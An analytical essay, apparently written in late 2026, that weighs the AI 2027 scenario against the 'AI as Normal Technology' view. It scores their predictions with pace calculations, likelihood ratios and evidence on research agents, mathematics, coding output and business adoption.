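*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test like the one in the second row. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled nearly all the engineering by themselves, but they dropped promising ideas after small experiments and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats.

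Someone who expects AI to automate research soon could blame the failures on the scaffold, the software through which the model uses tools and keeps track of its work. In a survey before the main runs, two-thirds of respondents said the scaffold's limitations might explain a failure. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in that company's own scaffold. Most of the failures recurred, which makes the scaffold a less convincing explanation. But a single extra run can't rule it out, and the team had spent less time refining the second scaffold.

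Supporters of *AI 2027* have other ways to explain the result away. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. The coauthors also disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became locked into early conclusions. Most importantly, Kirgis and colleagues themselves point out that automating AI research may not require open-ended projects of this kind. Supporters of *AI 2027* could accept every finding in the study and still say that progress will come from tasks with clear scores.

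A second remedy is for each side to commit in advance to what it would give up. The survey shows why it helps to record expectations. The median respondent gave a paper only a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections shouldn't have changed many minds. The engineering was more surprising, because nine of 11 respondents had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and the agents overcame every obstacle except one software bug. Without the survey, readers might have remembered only the rejections, which fit the core team's known position. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are on that team, disclose that they consider runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. No one who wrote *AI 2027* took part, but the team says it would welcome opponents as collaborators in later studies.

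Both sides have already said what could make their forecasts wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of the *AI 2027* team names things that could delay his forecasts, such as AI lacking a good enough way to learn and remember continuously, or a worldwide compute shortage around 2028 slowing progress more than he expects. An excuse named in advance is more credible than one invented afterwards, but needing it should still count against the scenario. How much depends on how probable each side considered the excuse beforehand, so both should state that probability now.

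The third remedy is to keep a record of those losses. Suppose a scenario starts at 70% and fails three separate predictions. Each time, its supporters blame a different auxiliary assumption, which had a 50% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent and the other conditions of the first example hold, the scenario's odds halve each time. Its probability falls to 54%, then 37%, then 23%, even though no single result refuted it.

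A scenario should lose probability only once for the same excuse. If better evidence shows that companies do hide their strongest models, that one excuse can explain several disappointing years. A scenario can also regain probability when an excuse leads to a new prediction that succeeds. Suppose the first excuse leads to a prediction that is four times as likely to succeed if the scenario is true as if it is false. If the prediction succeeds, the scenario's probability would rise from 54% to 82%. This is the Bayesian version of Lakatos's distinction, and it explains why the discovery of Neptune strengthened Newton's theory.

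A scenario that predicts very little may never have a failed prediction to explain away, so the record should include successes as well as failures. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core thesis as a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That makes it hard to refute, but it should also gain little support when events agree with it. Their more specific predictions, such as the one about forecasting elections, are easier to refute and deserve more credit if they succeed.

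### Bottlenecks that have not appeared yet

These remedies work only for assumptions that somebody can identify and test. A bottleneck that hasn't yet slowed anything down may be impossible to identify. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) give the example of energy for data centres. People didn't realise how important energy was until companies began to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. If AI progress is smooth today, that may be because no serious bottlenecks exist or because progress hasn't reached them. Smooth progress is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

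An observer has a slightly better chance of detecting a bottleneck early if someone has already thought of it. If compute is about to limit research, we would expect researchers to wait longer for experiments and companies to pay more for chips before progress slows. Such signs are worth tracking, but their absence is not evidence against a bottleneck that nobody has thought of.

### Acceleration in secret

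Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously inside companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. *Common Ground* says its authors disagree about whether this will happen, but all think that a secret acceleration would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

Secrecy makes the absence of warning signs weak evidence. Suppose an observer gives a 50% chance that a hidden acceleration is under way. If it is, outsiders have a 40% chance of noticing signs of it. If it isn't, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. When they notice nothing, the observer's estimate falls only to 39%. If disclosure rules raised the chance of noticing a real acceleration to 90%, noticing nothing would lower the estimate to 10%. Better access to company data therefore helps even when it reveals nothing alarming, because the absence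 of signs becomes stronger evidence against an acceleration.

### Forecasts that influence events

Forecasts about AI, unlike predictions of an asteroid's path, can affect the outcome because AI companies, investors and governments read them. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts can attract money and talent and so speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about the growing number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies worked to keep up with it because they feared falling behind. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

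A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose *AI 2027* persuades governments to slow down AI research, and no superintelligence appears. Critics could say the forecast failed, but its authors could reply that their warning had worked. Narayanan and Kapoor would have a similar defence if superintelligence did appear. Their view is partly a prescription, so they could say that people had made the wrong choices.

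Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. A team might predict how fast AI research will go if no major government restricts it and investment stays within a stated range. If either condition fails, the forecast is void and neither side can claim victory. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a different reason: they show decision-makers how their choices would affect the outcome.

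It also helps to test claims that depend less on what people expect. Spending on data centres responds strongly to forecasts. But whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest models depends mainly on the technology, so the answer would be much the same whichever scenario investors believed.

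## Scoring published scenarios against what happened

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025, so by December 2026 there were 20 months of events to compare them with. Such comparisons easily go wrong. Supporters remember the predictions that came true, critics remember the ones that didn't, and either can decide afterwards what a vague sentence meant. It helps to work in a fixed order:

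1. List every checkable claim in the scenario, with its date, before looking up the outcomes.
2. Separate the claims that contain numbers from the descriptions, which someone has to judge.
3. For the numbers, calculate how fast reality has moved relative to the scenario.
4. Ask of each claim whether a rival scenario predicted it too.

People often skip the last step. Without it, we may learn that a scenario was accurate, but not whether its accuracy is a reason to prefer it to its rival.

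### Pace relative to a scenario

A scenario can be right about what will happen but wrong about how soon. We can express the error in timing as a pace:

pace = time a change took in the scenario / time it took in reality

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario includes a $500 billion valuation in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the increase took about six months instead of two, or about 33% of the scenario's pace.

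We could instead compare the sizes of the changes by a given date, but this can give a different answer. Suppose a quantity doubles every year in a scenario, from 1 to 16 over four years, but in reality only reaches 4 in that time. The scenario reached 4 after two years, so the real pace was 50% of the predicted one. Measured by size, the quantity grew by 3 instead of the predicted 15, which is 20%. Comparing times is better if we want to correct the scenario's later dates.

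In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or December 2027 to July 2029. This calculation assumes that the later events will happen at all, which critics of the scenario dispute.

### How the *AI 2027* team graded itself

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they had helped write. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Allowing for this, they revised the period between full coding automation and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

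The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The largest shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, which was 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts.

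Part of that shortfall arose because the team, after publication, lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the story. Another grade depended on which version of the prediction was used. AI's time horizon had grown at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the team's model, but at 66% of the pace shown on a graph that the team had published with an error.

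The choice of average also affects the score. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They reasonably consider the separate count a worse indicator. It gives more weight to categories with more predictions. Suppose a scenario makes four predictions about compute, all exactly on pace, and one about research speed, which is at 10% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately gives 82%, while averaging by category gives 55%.

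This choice moves the projected start of the takeoff by 11 months. By the calculation above, a pace of 58% would delay it to April 2028, while 84% would put it in May 2027.

Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The objection is strong because everything in the later part of *AI 2027* depends on the research speed-up, and an average can hide a failure in that prediction.

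In July 2026 the team added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average. However, the team had also removed old predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the rise from 65% then doesn't come only from faster progress. A grader who wants to compare scores over time should keep scoring the old list and report the new list's score beside it.

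*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, was more generous. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that events were only about a month behind the scenario. But this means five months of predicted progress took about six, a pace of 83%. At that pace, events due at the end of 2027 would happen almost seven months late.

### Which predictions count in favour of *AI 2027*

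Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the descriptions were on pace. This table shows what evidence some of the outcomes provide in the dispute with the normal technology view.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome | Bearing on the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI personal assistants struggle to find users in 2025 | Correct | None: Narayanan and Kapoor also described unreliable agents |
| Coding agents begin to work like employees in 2025 | Mostly correct | Little: both views allow rapid technical progress |
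| Leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly favours *AI 2027*, since revenue requires customers |
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research by the end of 2025 | Far behind, by the team's own estimate | Slightly favours the normal technology view |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | Did not happen | Little: the rival view makes no forecast about this |

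The scenario's most impressive successes therefore provide little evidence for it over its rival. The failed prediction about China hardly favours the normal technology view either, but it weakens the part of *AI 2027* in which fear of China drives OpenBrain to race. The team also concedes that leading AI companies are less secure than OpenBrain is by this point in the story. The scenario's largest quantitative error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The team wonders whether it chose the wrong survey, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but the scenario should still lose some support for needing this excuse, as it should for the others.

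Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a pattern in these errors, with technical forecasts doing better than political ones. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and AI agents. It wrongly predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* have likewise done better than its political ones. If this pattern continues, we should trust its two endings less than its early chapters, because the endings depend on what governments and company leaders choose to do.

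### The team's newer forecasts

Kokotajlo uses the grades to make new forecasts. If events are roughly following the scenario but at 75% of its speed, he expects the rest to unfold at about that speed too. This method is weak because the scenario's early chapters overlap with what the normal technology view allows, so a match so far is poor evidence that events will keep following the scenario once the two accounts diverge.

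The team therefore also uses other methods. For most of 2026 it concentrated on the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

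One of the methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast and would have to make them 20 times as fast to reach the milestone. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) would have to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until May 2028. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates after the team ran them through its full model. He took this agreement as a reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and the team admits that it may have unconsciously preferred inputs that confirmed its views.

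Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the November update, the group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

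The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That figure covers all progress, including gains from extra compute, so it isn't directly comparable to the scenario's threefold speed-up for algorithms. Under the most aggressive version of the team's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The team reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been so wrong.

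The August grade, which put events behind the scenario, was an average over many measures. The November comparison, which put events ahead, used a single measure, for which the team had previously relied on rough guesses. The November figure concerns the quantity that matters most to the scenario, but it depends heavily on one report whose best evidence Anthropic redacted. In the report's favour, Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

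Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that people have changed their minds too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but now has several objections:

- METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more experiments to run. In one model, experimental compute at twice its usual level would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.
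- To attribute most of the acceleration to AI, Tadepalli had assumed that it made researchers seven times as fast. He now calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3.
- METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that outperforms experts at everything.

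The last objection matters most for choosing between the scenarios, because someone who thinks that further progress will require data from the outside world would have expected much the same result as METR found. The result is still good evidence that AI is starting to speed up AI research, and it should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives early.

### How the normal technology authors read the same period

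In a July 2026 conference talk, transcribed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the evidence so far is very consistent with his and Kapoor's framework. He said the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure their work around a technology, has not really begun, even in software engineering. He also reported that, over about two years, the accuracy of AI agents from three leading companies rose dramatically in his team's measurements, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds every time at the tasks it can do. An agent that always completes the same 70% of its tasks is much more useful than one that might fail at any task 30% of the time, although both have an accuracy of 70%.

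The economic data also look normal. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

This evidence can't produce a grade like the one the *AI 2027* team gave itself, because Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains too few dated numbers to calculate a pace. In AI as Normal Technology, they explain that the core of their thesis is an account of how AI affects society, not a forecast of particular effects. Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as self-improving AI intervenes, so it could pass every test until such a discontinuity arrived. The average growth and low unemployment don't favour the framework much over *AI 2027*, which puts the economic upheaval after the automation of research.

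The reliability measurements are slightly better evidence, although both accounts predicted unreliable agents in 2025. Such measurements would support the normal technology view more strongly if agents were still unreliable after AI had automated most research.

To score the two accounts on equal terms, somebody would have to write down the numbers that the normal technology view implies, get Narayanan and Kapoor to approve them, and later compare them with what happens. Their newest project, announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), is a step in this direction. It is a research organisation that will regularly repeat their tests of open-ended AI research with newer models. They expect AI to do far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, and believe the gap is growing. If the agents' papers began to be accepted,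 that would be public evidence against their view.

### Other forecasters' records

Standalone forecasts are easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. Some of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and which Todd joined in August 2025.

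| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, more than most expected | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
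| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

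Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of growth curves. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so a comparable rise from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%.

These results don't show that the same people will be right about the next few years. The first two rows of the table both depend on how fast AI improves at tasks with checkable answers, so they are closer to one surprise than two. A forecaster who always guessed high would have done well in this period but would do badly if progress stalled.

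Such scores also give little evidence about who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters also estimated the risk of human extinction. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But there was no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk. We should expect this if the disagreement about risk concerns later events, such as whether people can control AI that is far more capable than they are, because someone can predict benchmark scores well without any special knowledge of those events.

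### New mathematics

Both camps in *Common Ground* expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The most striking evidence against this has since come from mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof was checked by computer, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart.

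Few people expected this. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

On an ordinary reading, the shared prediction failed more than two years before its deadline. A defender could say that mathematics isn't science, or that Claude didn't work independently because Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with it on the Riemann hypothesis. The essay defined neither "science" nor "independently", so these objections can't be dismissed outright. Still, the failure suggests that both camps overestimated the gap Todd describes, at least where a computer can check the answer.

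The result still favours *AI 2027* somewhat. The *AI 2027* team had accepted the prediction "only barely", because they thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible, while Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it soon. Neither side gave a probability. Suppose the *AI 2027* team would have given such discoveries a 25% chance by the end of 2026, and Kapoor and Narayanan 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.5, which would raise someone's belief in *AI 2027* from 20% to 38%.

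Concluding much more would be a mistake, because *AI 2027* depends on AI making discoveries in AI research, where checking an idea often requires long experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this directly by asking AI agents to invent a training technique that would match the gains from one in a recent paper, which the models had never seen, by human researchers. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of those gains. The test covered only one technique and predates the Riemann proof by a month, but it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between checkable and open-ended work.

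### More code but few more releases

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, a smaller rise than we might expect if AI writes most of a program. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that downloads did not rise to match either increase.

Narayanan had an explanation ready in his July talk. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can answer for. In his rough estimate, writing and debugging were only about a third of the work, and AI hasn't reduced the rest. We can put his estimate into Amdahl's law. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding, so if a third of the work goes 2.8 times as fast,

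speedup = 1 / (2/3 + (1/3) / 2.8) = 1.27

This predicts 27% more output, close to the 30% that the economists found. The match may be partly luck, because the 180% is the largest effect in the study and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Still, a bottleneck outside coding would produce roughly this modest a rise in releases. If that bottleneck remained, even instant coding would raise output by only 50%.

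The finding is weaker evidence against *AI 2027* than it looks, because *AI 2027* also predicted bottlenecks of this kind until strong AGI arrived. If the finding was 80% likely under the normal technology view and 60% likely under *AI 2027*, the likelihood ratio is 0.75, and a 20% probability for *AI 2027* would fall to 16%. A gap this large between AI's coding and its research output at a leading AI company several years from now would be much stronger evidence against the scenario.

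### Business adoption

Adoption is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, and most surveys show it rising gradually. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies are trying AI much faster than they are profiting from it, as the normal technology view predicts when a technology's users have yet to reorganise.

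These surveys again found roughly what *AI 2027* predicted for this period. Both camps wrote in *Common Ground* that industries would hand over tasks to AI fairly gradually until strong AGI arrived. The surveys' likelihood ratio is therefore only slightly below 1.

Revenue, however, suggests faster diffusion. The largest AI company's sales were about 70% higher than even *AI 2027* had forecast for September 2026, and customers don't usually spend that much on technology they aren't using. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a small number of programmers and software companies account for much of the spending, which would be compatible with slow diffusion elsewhere. A breakdown of revenue by industry would test that reply better than another count of users.

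If we treat the adoption figures as neutral, the mathematical results and the coding study together give a likelihood ratio of 2.5 × 0.75, or about 1.9. Someone who initially gave *AI 2027* a 20% chance of being right over the normal technology view would now give it 32%. The inputs are only illustrative, but with any plausible numbers the change is small compared with how startling the events were. The adoption surveys could become much more informative if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will take over AI research in 2027, because several years of gradual growth after that would be strong evidence against *AI 2027*.
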